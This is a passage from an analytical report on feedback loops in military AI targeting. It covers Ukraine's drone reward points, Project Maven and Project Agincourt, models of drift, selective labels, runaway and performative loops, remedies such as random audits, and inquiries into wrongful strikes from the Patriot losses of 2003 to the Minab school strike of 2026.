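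The market has since grown. More than 400 units have ordered over 500,000 drones, and their purchases of all kinds exceed 33 billion hryvnias (roughly $750 million), according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

The government influences what units target by changing how many points each result earns. By August 2025 a tank was worth only 8 points and a drone pilot 25, a battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports that in September 2025 the government doubled the reward for killing or wounding soldiers and made capturing a soldier worth ten times as much as killing one. The bonus for prisoners shows that a points system can also encourage restraint.

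Units reported over 18,000 Russian soldiers "eliminated" by drones that September, twice the figure for October 2024. The increase doesn't show how well the incentive worked, because Ukraine may have had more drones and more units in the scheme, and a higher reward gives crews a reason to film and submit hits they would not have reported before. The agency that verified the hits also promotes the programme, and no outside body appears to have checked a sample.

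Under the scheme, a unit's incentive to attack a target depends on how easily it can film the result as well as on the points offered. Its expected reward is roughly the points multiplied by the chance of a hit and the chance of getting acceptable video. Suppose a crew has a 60% chance of hitting a tank in the open and a 90% chance of filming the result. Its expected reward is 8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 4.3 points. For a drone pilot hiding in a cellar, the crew might have a 30% chance of a hit and a 50% chance of usable video, for an expected reward of 25 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3.8 points. The crew can therefore expect more points from attacking the tank, even though the government offers about three times as many for the pilot.

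The government has partly responded by rewarding more kinds of work. The scheme now covers reconnaissance and ground robots, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has extended it to snipers and air defence, with a multiplier for innovation. According to dev.ua, the new categories still require verifiable results. A crew has much less evidence to submit when it scares an enemy column into turning back, or recognises a civilian car and leaves it alone.

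### Drone video as training data

The videos can also help to train AI. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the digital ministry before he became defence minister, said the competition between units had produced "high-quality data" and an understanding of "the mathematics of war". Another source of footage is OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from Ukrainian drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours since 2022.

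Ukraine shares labelled combat data with developers and allies. One channel is Brave1 Dataroom, a project with Palantir that lets developers build AI systems using the military's data. The data is valuable to foreign developers because no test range can reproduce years of camouflage, jamming, smoke and bad weather. Sharing it also gives Ukraine better software for weapons that its allies may later supply.

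However, confirmed hits make an unbalanced training set. A typical clip shows a target that a crew found, chose, struck and filmed well enough to earn points. Engineers building a detector also need examples of lorries that turned out to be civilian, soldiers whom no drone detected and attacks that crews called off. Full flight recordings like OCHI's contain many more of these cases, but someone has to find and label them.

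Verification guards fairly well against a unit that invents a kill or claims another unit's, since the agency would otherwise be giving away drones for nothing. Engineers, however, need to know whether the target was identified correctly, and verification is less certain to catch that kind of error. A farmer whom a crew mistook for a soldier may therefore enter the training data as a confirmed enemy.

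Near the Ukrainian front, most civilians have fled and a large share of the vehicles are military. A detector that performs well there may produce mostly false alarms in a city full of ordinary traffic, where real targets are much rarer. An ally that uses the data also needs to add civilian scenes from the places where it expects to fight and choose a new detection threshold.

### Who is missing from the loops

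| | XVIII Airborne Corps | Navy's Project AMMO | Ukraine's ePoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the feedback | Soldiers in exercises and deployments | Underwater vehicles' sensors and monitoring software | Combat units |
| In what form | Talks with engineers, exercise results | Sensor data, drift alarms | Video in DELTA |
| What changes | Algorithms, display, procedure, suppliers | Detection models | Units' equipment, prices, data for developers |
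| Reported speed | 90-day cycle | A few days | 6 to 10 days for deliveries |
| What the programme measured | Staffing and speed | Update time | Confirmed hits and orders |
| Who checked | A hired test company; the Corps supplied the study's data | DIU, the Navy and vendors | Brave1 |

Project Maven hired the MORSE Corporation to test and evaluate its software continuously, and testers attended the exercises. This is better than relying on users' impressions, but the programme still controlled the results. The Pentagon's inspector general, who is more independent, published two reports connected with the project. In one, the inspector general approved of the project's contract management and recommended that the team document its processes more thoroughly. The other was about the security of a network the project used. Neither report covered whether Maven identified targets correctly.

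Probasco does not mention lawyers among the participants. They may have attended, because the exercises included a step for narrowing the list to lawful targets, but nothing in her account suggests that a lawyer's objection led to a new version. Lawyers would probably notice different faults. Maven's map outlines possible targets in yellow and schools, hospitals and friendly forces in blue. An artillery officer may be satisfied if the colours are easy to tell apart, but a lawyer might ask when anyone last checked the blue outlines, or how the map shows an unlisted clinic.

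Civilians have no obvious way to give feedback through any of these loops. Organisers can't reasonably invite villagers to a classified exercise, but they could put school buses, ambulances and farm machinery among the practice targets and count how often the system nominates them. In Ukraine, the government could award points for well-documented decisions not to fire. Crews could easily fake claims by filming any passing car and saying they had spared it, so reviewers would have to check claims at random and keep the reward small.

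Data from the systems might help investigators later. Manson told Hendrix that some people believe Maven could make the military more accountable, because the system tags every piece of data and lets someone trace how it moved. That accountability would depend on the military letting an outsider see the records.

Failed updates are rarely publicized, so the published record looks better than the overall experience. Manson describes one failure in which the Pentagon collected a large store of images of Chinese ships and trained Maven's algorithms on them, intending to install the algorithms on cheap drones. Ocean spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track of a ship. Engineers also struggled to put the algorithms on the vendors' drones, and the vendors preferred their own software, which Manson understands had less data behind it. The feedback and training data were available,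 but the companies that controlled the drones had little reason to use them.

### Plans for Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. According to The National Law Review, his memorandum directs the office that manages unmanned systems to try a new way of buying them that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises quick testing and fielding. This resembles the Corps' work on Maven, but also includes manufacturers. For example, if operators complain that a drone's camera fogs up, the manufacturer could change the housing while programmers retrain the detector.

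The connection could solve the problem Manson described if contracts require vendors to accept shared data and software. But the groups it is meant to connect do not include lawyers or independent testers, so it could also repeat the Corps' omissions. The National Law Review expects the unmanned systems office to handle development testing and a Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare to handle operational testing, training and deployment.

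The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a one-page timetable on 30 November. The timetable kept the October 2027 target for the command to begin operating. It required them to send implementation guidance to the forces by 4 December, discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memorandum, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

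There is no public example yet of the project changing a system in response to feedback. The approved mission includes the phrases "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", the latter meaning that the enemy should spend more than the United States does. Cost is easy to measure, but a cheap drone that hits the wrong lorry can still look good by that measure. The task force that would deploy the drones has a strong interest in finding faults that endanger its own troops or waste ammunition. It has less reason to look for mistakes that only people on the ground would notice. It also has less than ten months before the command is due to start work.

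## Models of how feedback loops drift

Faster updates give a targeting system more chances to move away from what its testers approved, even if no single release is faulty. This gradual departure, called drift, can affect the software or the standards of the people using it. Researchers have studied it mainly in policing, lending and medicine, so most of the military examples below are hypothetical.

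### Four kinds of drift

The first kind of drift is a change in the inputs. Suppose engineers trained a detector to find launchers in photographs of dry fields, and then it snows. The same launchers now appear against a different background. A drift alarm like the one in the Navy's mine-detection project can detect the change in the images, but only newly labelled images show whether the detector is making more mistakes.

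The second is a change in what an appearance means, usually because the enemy adapts. Suppose the enemy starts hiding launchers under the tarpaulins of ordinary lorries. Covered lorries were always common, so the images look much as they did last month and the alarm does not go off. But if one covered lorry in 500 used to hide a launcher and one in 20 does now, the detector should give the same picture a higher score. To detect this change, analysts have to find out what was under the tarpaulins of a fresh sample of lorries, including some the detector did not flag.

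In the third kind of drift, the loop itself produces wrong labels, as when engineers train on an officer's mistaken approval of a crane as a target. Testing on other approvals won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes. To find them, someone has to relabel a sample using independent evidence.

The fourth is a change in people's standards. Reviewers may check less carefully because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this bias as persisting with new AI tools. Commanders may also widen the group of permitted targets, as Israeli officers said happened when the threshold for Lavender fell. A force can detect the first change by giving this month's reviewers some of last year's cases and comparing their decisions with the original ones. It can detect the second by comparing the threshold and target definition in use with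 those in the approval documents. Widening the group of targets is drift if nobody with the authority to approve the change has done so, even if the commander had good reasons for it.

It can be hard to tell which kind of drift is happening. If officers reject fewer nominations than they did in spring, the detector may have improved or the officers may have become careless. *TRACE* (2026), a test dataset for systems in which people and machines share control, points out that drift sets off no alarm. It adds that organisations usually log human actions, AI predictions and sensor readings separately, and rarely align them in time. Most existing tests for drift cover one sensor stream, one model and one decision-maker, so they would miss much of what can go wrong between a detector and its reviewers.

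### When approvals become labels

The reviewer in the running example approves 309 nominations, 162 of the 180 right ones and 147 of the 490 wrong ones. If engineers count every approval as a confirmed target, 48% of their new labels are false. The table also includes a case in which reviewers come to approve 60% of the wrong nominations after some months, and a more careful team that approves only 8%.

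| Share of wrong nominations approved | Approvals | Mistakes among them | Share of labels that are false | Agreement with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 201 | 39 | 19% | 30% |
| 30% | 309 | 147 | 48% | 46% |
| 60% | 456 | 294 | 64% | 68% |

Agreement, the share of nominations that the reviewer approves, rises as the labels get worse. A headquarters that praised units for high agreement would therefore praise those supplying the worst training data.

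Rejections make much better labels. If the reviewer approves 30% of the detector's false alarms, 343 of the 361 objects she rejects really are not targets. Retraining on her decisions could therefore improve the detector at first. How far it improves depends on whether her mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the 147 false alarms she approves are all cranes, and she recognises every other kind of false alarm. A detector retrained to reproduce her decisions exactly would nominate only the 309 objects she approves, raising its precision from 27% to 52%. It would also stop nominating the 18 real targets she had rejected. She would then agree with every nomination, so her feedback would contain no more corrections and the detector would go on nominating cranes.

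Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar loop using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients. The model predicted which patients would die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctors believe it, they may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. When doctors always followed the model, its false alarm rate rose with each update, while a standard measure of how well it ranked patients stayed flat. In another run, a model that was never updated did better than one updated inside the loop, though worse than one updated on clean records. The effect was considerably weaker when doctors were sceptical of the model.

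*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a second simulation study, tested automatic ways to find the false labels. These methods worked poorly, and on one dataset no better than chance, because the errors followed a pattern rather than being random. Adam, Chang and colleagues also warn that a "silent trial", in which a model makes predictions that no doctor sees, cannot reveal the loop. The same is true of the shadow mode that cautious engineers use before a release, because nominations that nobody acts on can't corrupt any labels.

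Overall accuracy can also rise while a model's bias grows. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports an experiment in which a training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds, with a model supplying some of the labels. Average accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model labelled half the samples and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%. The model's bias towards the label "dog" grew in both cases, and faster in the second. A targeting detector could similarly improve on most vehicles because it has more data, but become worse on cranes.

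A mistake can also multiply without any retraining. Suppose a language model reports that a warehouse holds rockets, and three officers repeat this in their own summaries. The next day the model reads four reports that all go back to one guess. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulated such loops. The model's confidence and the users' trust determined whether one, two or three people repeated its report, without adding new evidence. Training the models to account for where reports came from reduced the measures of drift and error by 65% to 91% on average, depending on the model and the measure. The simulation used a fixed formula in place of real people, but a headquarters could apply the idea by numbering every original observation and requiring later reports to cite the number.

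### Outcomes nobody observes

So far the labels have been wrong, but most objects in a war never get a reliable label at all. Computer scientists speak of "selective labels" when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers formalised the problem in 2017. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, engineers want to estimate

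P(Y = 1 | X)

which in targeting would be the probability that an object with appearance X is a real target. From the recorded outcomes they can estimate only

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

where D = 1 means that a person selected the object. The two can differ greatly if the person noticed something that is not in X.

In the running example, the detector and then the reviewer select which objects can be struck. The detector leaves 9,330 of the 10,000 objects unflagged and the reviewer rejects another 361, so at most 309 are struck. Suppose investigators then establish beyond doubt that 162 of the 309 were real targets. Strictly, the engineers can infer nothing from this about the other 9,691 objects. The base rate is 1.6% if none of those is a target and 98.5% if all of them are. The higher figure is implausible, but the engineers can't rule it out from the outcome records alone.

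Some methods can narrow such a range, but they fit targeting badly. The 2018 paper proposes treating human decisions as labels when people consistently decide the same way, but the reviewer in the example consistently mistakes cranes for launchers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between people. If similar cases go to a strict officer and a lenient one, the lenient officer's extra approvals reveal outcomes that would have stayed unknown under the strict one. The 2023 paper calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong".

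*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtained exact answers under two conditions. The recorded data must account for whatever determined which outcomes were visible, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. An officer who phones a contact before deciding may break the first condition by using information that isn't in the data. A no-strike list is meant to give some targets no chance of selection, which breaks the second. Without these conditions, the paper gives only partial answers when the decision-maker knew more than the algorithm.

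A bank can grant a few loans at random to learn whether applicants it would normally reject would repay. An army can't lawfully strike a building to find out what it was, so it has to use surveillance, captured documents or site visits.

### An urn that sends patrols back

Selective observation becomes a loop if people choose where to look next based on what they found before. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using the example of software that directs police patrols based on crime records. Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

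A drone looking for launchers in two districts could behave the same way. Suppose it finds one on 20% of flights over the north and 40% of flights over the south. Ensign and colleagues' standard is to search each area in proportion to what is there, so a third of the flights should go north. The urn starts with 10 records for each district, and planners update the split after every 100 flights. The table shows average results.

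| Round | Flights north / south | Launchers found north / south | Records afterwards north / south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 20 | 20 / 30 |
| 2 | 40 / 60 | 8 / 24 | 28 / 54 |
| 3 | 34 / 66 | 7 / 26 | 35 / 80 |
| 4 | 30 / 70 | 6 / 28 | 41 / 108 |
| 20 | 14 / 86 | 3 / 34 | 101 / 627 |

The split is almost right in the third round but keeps shifting afterward. The south has more records partly because it has more launchers and partly because the drone goes there more often, and in the urn model, both count as evidence of launchers.

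Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the busier area gets every patrol, even if the true rates are 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on chance and the starting records. But with rates of 10% and 11% and an even start, the average process would give the busier area nine patrols in ten only after its records had grown to about 31 billion times their starting number. Chance could produce a lopsided split much sooner. So could deleting old records, because new finds would then outweigh the starting records faster.

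They also ran the urn with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. It started with 609 balls for one area and 379 for another, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The estimated crime rates would have justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share assigned to that area rose to 100%.

Their correction is to discard finds in proportion to visits. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software drops 90% of the incidents that patrols find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In the second round above, planners would keep 60% of the north's 8 finds and 40% of the south's 24, leaving 4.8 and 9.6, the true ratio of one to two. With this correction, the Oakland urn appeared to settle at the right share. The researchers also tried it on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program. The uncorrected predictions varied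 widely from run to run, while the corrected ones were still noisy but stayed near the right ratio. A military version would need an accurate log of flights and a sensor that spots launchers equally well in both districts. Forest in one district would prevent that equal detection.

Reports that don't depend on patrols also help, but they don't remove the loop. If independent reports at the true rates had half the weight in the drone example, the north's share of flights would settle at about 27% instead of 33%. Real reports may also be skewed, since people in some districts may be unwilling or unable to report to an army.

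*FairSense* (2025), which analyses the long-term effects of software that uses machine learning, notes that a short-lived rise in crime or an inaccurate prediction could start the policing loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive software in Baltimore with the older practice of sending police to recent hot spots. Both developed feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other cities had found. An army therefore can't assume that analysts working without software will avoid the loop, and it can't predict the loop's direction without examining the starting records.

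### Stable models and accurate models

In the urn model, the true rates stay the same wherever the patrols go, but predictions can change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. Their example is a bank that predicts a customer will default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. A model θₛ is stable if it satisfies

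θₛ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

where ℓ is the error on a case Z. In other words, engineers who retrain a stable model on the data that its own use produces will get the same model back.

Suppose a program predicts the percentage of months in which troops will be attacked in a certain type of village. Higher predictions lead to more raids, and raids provoke attacks. If the program predicts 50%, attacks occur in 70% of months. Engineers retrain it to predict 70%, the army raids more often, and attacks rise to 75%. After the next update, the program predicts 75% and attacks rise to 76.25%. With further updates, both figures settle at about 76.7%.

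These figures come from a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues, adapted to villages. The program predicts 0.5 + θ, and the true rate is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the feedback. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.267 if μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25. The prediction then matches the records, so it passes an ordinary accuracy check. But the records don't show how many of the attacks resulted from raids the program prompted.

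A stable model can have a higher error than another model, even when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. In this example, the lowest error comes from θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. This model predicts attacks in 90% of months, and its use brings the actual rate to 80%. Although its prediction is 10 percentage points too high, its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point, because more extreme behaviour is easier to predict. A team that judged the program only by its error would therefore have a reason to prefer the version that provokes more attacks.

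Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Under similar conditions, there is a limit on how far the stable model can be from the best one, though that limit can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible one and standard retraining leads to it. The neural networks in modern detectors don't generally have bowl-shaped error functions, so the guarantees don't apply to them directly.

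Feedback can also make a correct prediction look false. If software warns of an ambush and the convoy takes another road, no ambush happens. Engineers who retrain the software on that record may produce a version that rates the original road as safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem for risk scores that already guide decisions, and shows that the score that replaces the old one is miscalibrated.

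In the basic theory of performative prediction, the world reacts to each model as if it were the first anyone had used (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). Their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, also covers newer versions of the theory in which the past affects the reaction. It sorts the problems by how much the organisation knows about the world's reaction, since an organisation that could simulate it could retrain many times before releasing anything.

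### Assumptions that fail in war

These models probably fail most seriously in assuming that the enemy responds only to the software version now in use. An enemy who has learned to fool version 12 still knows the trick after engineers restore version 11, so the rollback doesn't bring back the data on which version 11 did well. The enemy may also invent a response that appears nowhere in the records, so the force can't simulate it in advance.

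Strikes also remove the launchers that the software counts. In the urn model, the drone can find launchers in the south at the same rate forever. If the force destroys them, or their crews move north, finds in the south will fall. That could correct the imbalance, provided that the software gives older records less weight and enough flights still go north to detect the change.

A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building was, and the force that carried it out may record its own belief about the building as the result. This makes the feedback loop worse in targeting than in the standard models of lending, which assume that a bank learns the outcome of each loan it makes.

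Other assumptions exaggerate the danger. Adam and colleagues (2022) assume in most of their runs that every false alarm becomes a false label, but some officers reject nominations and some investigators correct the record. Many of the results also take dozens of updates or a thousand days to develop, and a short air campaign may end after two or three updates. The models are good evidence that these mechanisms are possible, but not of how fast they would develop in a real war.

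### A simulated proportionality assessment

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates drift in a military decision. In the simulation, an officer and an AI system spend an hour assessing whether a planned attack would be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attack is a fictional cyberattack that disables an air defence network in a coastal city for 60 minutes so that aircraft can get through, but it could also cut hospital data links and maritime traffic controls.

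The model tracks six quantities, each of which changes the others. The starting values are:

- human expertise, 0.50;
- AI competence, 0.40;
- shared awareness of the situation, 0.25;
- trust in the AI, 0.40;
- authority delegated to the AI, 0.20;
- the officer's mental workload, 0.30.

Two of the loops reinforce themselves. In one, better explanations speed up learning on both sides. In the other, good AI performance raises trust and authority, which brings in more data and may improve performance. Three other loops act as brakes. Uncertainty reduces the AI's authority, greater authority leads to more review, and a workload above a safety limit reduces both the AI's authority and the pace of tasks.

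During the first 30 minutes, expertise, competence and trust rise, and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the period. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal test, so the planners must delay, abort or redesign the attack. They conclude that the balance is fragile when uncertainty is high.

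Much of this result follows from how they built the model. Authority changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. If the last weight were 0.8 instead of 0.25, authority would fall from the first minute. Maathuis and Cools present these weights as a strict oversight policy but do not estimate them from real planning teams.

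The score turns negative largely because the model makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority. In law, military advantage is what the attack is expected to achieve, and that doesn't shrink just because an officer stops delegating work to a program. Withdrawing the AI's authority could slow planning, but it could also improve the estimate of civilian harm. A model that assumed this improvement might have produced a better score after the withdrawal.

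Some of the equations also match their descriptions poorly. The text describes one term in the workload equation as the relief that automation provides. As printed, that term subtracts the share of work still done by hand, so automating more work makes workload grow faster. The paper says the simulation is useful because it reproduces expected military behaviour, such as taking authority from the AI under uncertainty, but the modellers wrote that behaviour into the equations. The simulation is still a good way to make assumptions visible and argue about them, but the 44% figure isn't evidence about how real officers would perform.

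### The claim that feedback steadily improves control

Liu and Xu (2025) take a more optimistic view in *Human-controllable AI*. They describe systems that record whether people accept, modify or reject an AI's output and use those records to improve the AI. They say this improves both the system's efficiency and "human oversight quality over time", but offer no test of the claim in that discussion. Their example is a customer-service program whose weaknesses are visible in how human agents rewrite its replies.

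The claim is plausible where people can recognise a bad answer and soon learn the outcome. A customer who gets a useless reply will usually write again. In targeting, however, an officer may approve a crane as a launcher and never hear that she was wrong. In the running example, her feedback alone could raise the detector's precision to 52% but no higher. To improve it further, the engineers would need information that she doesn't have.

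Recording decisions doesn't necessarily make her a better overseer, either. She could learn from confirmed mistakes if someone showed them to her. Otherwise, she gets more practice at approving cranes, and the rising agreement rate gives her a reason to feel confident.

### How well the remedies work

A truth set is a collection of objects that analysts have identified without the detector or its usual reviewers, for instance from captured equipment or photographs taken on the ground. If every new version of the detector has to be tested on it, false labels in the training data will show up as mistakes in the test. But the objects that are easiest to verify may also be the easiest to recognise, and the set goes out of date when the enemy changes its camouflage. Testers have to keep adding new objects and prevent engineers from training on them.

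In a blind second review, another analyst judges the object without seeing the detector's score or the first decision. With the pairs of reviewers compared earlier, the share of false labels falls from 48% to 23% if their mistakes are independent, and to 34% if the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes. The second reviewer should preferably use different evidence and be new to the detector, so that they haven't picked up its errors. In 2022, Adam and colleagues suggested that hospitals record doctors' opinions before and after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients. Engineers could then leave unreliable predictions out of the next update.

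If the force regularly plants known mistakes among the nominations, as in the exercise suggested earlier, it can detect a falling standard of review. Out of 50 planted mistakes, a team that passes 30% would approve about 15 and a team that passes 60% would approve about 30, a difference too large to be chance. The planted cases must look ordinary, or the reviewers will learn to spot them. A separate safeguard must also remove every planted case before the approved list goes to anyone who can carry out a strike. This method can't test how reviewers handle new enemy tactics, because the testers can plant only the kinds of mistakes they already know.

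Random audits are the best protection against selective labels. Analysts could check 10% of the 361 rejected objects and 2% of the 9,330 unflagged ones. That is about 220 objects, or roughly 55 hours of work at 15 minutes each. They would find about two real targets among the rejected objects, and each would count as 10 in the estimate for the whole group. The urn correction uses the same weighting principle when it gives less weight to finds from places that people visit often. Analysts would usually find no real targets among the unflagged objects, so they would have to combine several audits to estimate how many were missed. The sample must be random because analysts who choose what to check will look where they already expect mistakes.

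A frozen reference version is an old model that engineers keep running beside the current one. Its disagreements with the current model give analysts a short list of objects to check. The disagreement alone doesn't show which version is right, and both may make the same mistake. Adam and colleagues' 2022 study also supports keeping the original training data. When engineers kept it, updating more often made little difference to the damage from the feedback loop, but when they discarded old data as new data arrived, frequent updates made the damage worse. But in war, old data may teach a detector to look for camouflage that the enemy has abandoned.

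Finally, a force can limit how much a system may change before officials must approve it again. Because small updates add up, it should measure the change from the last approved version. If each release changes the decision on a different 2% of a fixed set of test objects, a 5% limit would stop the third release. The limit should also cover thresholds, target definitions and incentives such as Ukraine's reward points, because these can change what a force attacks without any change to the model. A poor result in a random audit should also trigger a new review, because the enemy may have changed even if the system hasn't. Officials could then narrow the area where the detector runs or suspend it until engineers have new labels.

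## What investigations of wrongful strikes show about correction

A random audit can correct a label before anyone acts on it, whereas an inquiry after a wrongful strike comes too late. But investigators can question the crew, replay the video and sometimes visit the site, so they may learn more about the object that was struck than anyone else does. Their findings help prevent the next mistake only if someone uses them to change a rule, database entry, training course or program.

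### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire either on an operator's command or automatically. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

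The British inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed overly broad classification criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the battery's crew needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the aircraft around them. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and taught them little about false alarms.

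Commanders reacted quickly, but their correction was easy to undo. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders told batteries to keep launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone made the launcher ready. On 2 April a Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

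The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot radars observed friendly aircraft so often that even a tiny error rate made a fatal mistake likely, which is another example of the base-rate problem. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

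The Army changed the software and the procedures, but crews' expertise seems to have improved less. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the losses, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that training still did not prepare crews well enough to supervise the automation. Every new crew has to learn when to doubt the screen, whereas engineers can install a tighter software rule once.

### The Kabul drone strike of 2021

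On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomb at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, drone crews followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. Intelligence had warned of an attack with that kind of car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water, and the team interpreted his errands as preparations for a bombing. A missile then killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children, according to ProPublica.

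The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) notes that the Pentagon first defended the strike, then accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. That November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. Among other measures, he recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the team's conclusions.

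A team can misidentify a target without any faulty algorithm. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos argues that armies should keep people in lethal decisions in close combat, but he also thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. His story supports the second claim better than the first, because human judgment failed.

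A program given the same warning about a white Toyota might well have reached the same conclusion as the team in Kabul. A second reviewer, whether a person or a program, needs separate evidence, such as from a call to the aid organisation, and the authority to delay the strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the American campaign against Iran, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, in a building that had once been part of it. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself.

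Teachers had been phoning parents to collect their children because bombs were falling on Tehran. Some pupils had left and some parents had just arrived, so the school register is not enough to establish who died. Iranian officials supplied most of the early figures. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm the number given by Iran's ambassador in Geneva, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cited a higher one from the New York Times. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who objected that only regime sources had confirmed any figure.

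Airwars later answered much of that objection by identifying 157 of the dead by name. Femena's *The children of Minab* (2026) gives another breakdown, and Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) cites one from a local prosecutor.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab on the first day, via the Associated Press | At least 108 | Bodies at the hospital; the doctors thought it an undercount |
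| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, via Stewart and Ali | 150 | All students |
| Minab's prosecutor, via Shalev | 156 | 120 of them schoolchildren |
| Iranian state media, via the Associated Press | 168 | No breakdown |
| Femena | 168 | 110 of them students |
| Iranian authorities, via Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | No full breakdown |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 named, of whom 123 were children |
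| US government | No figure | |

The Airwars count deserves the most trust because it lists names that others can check. But the differences hardly matter for correcting a target list, because the building was a working school according to all the counts.

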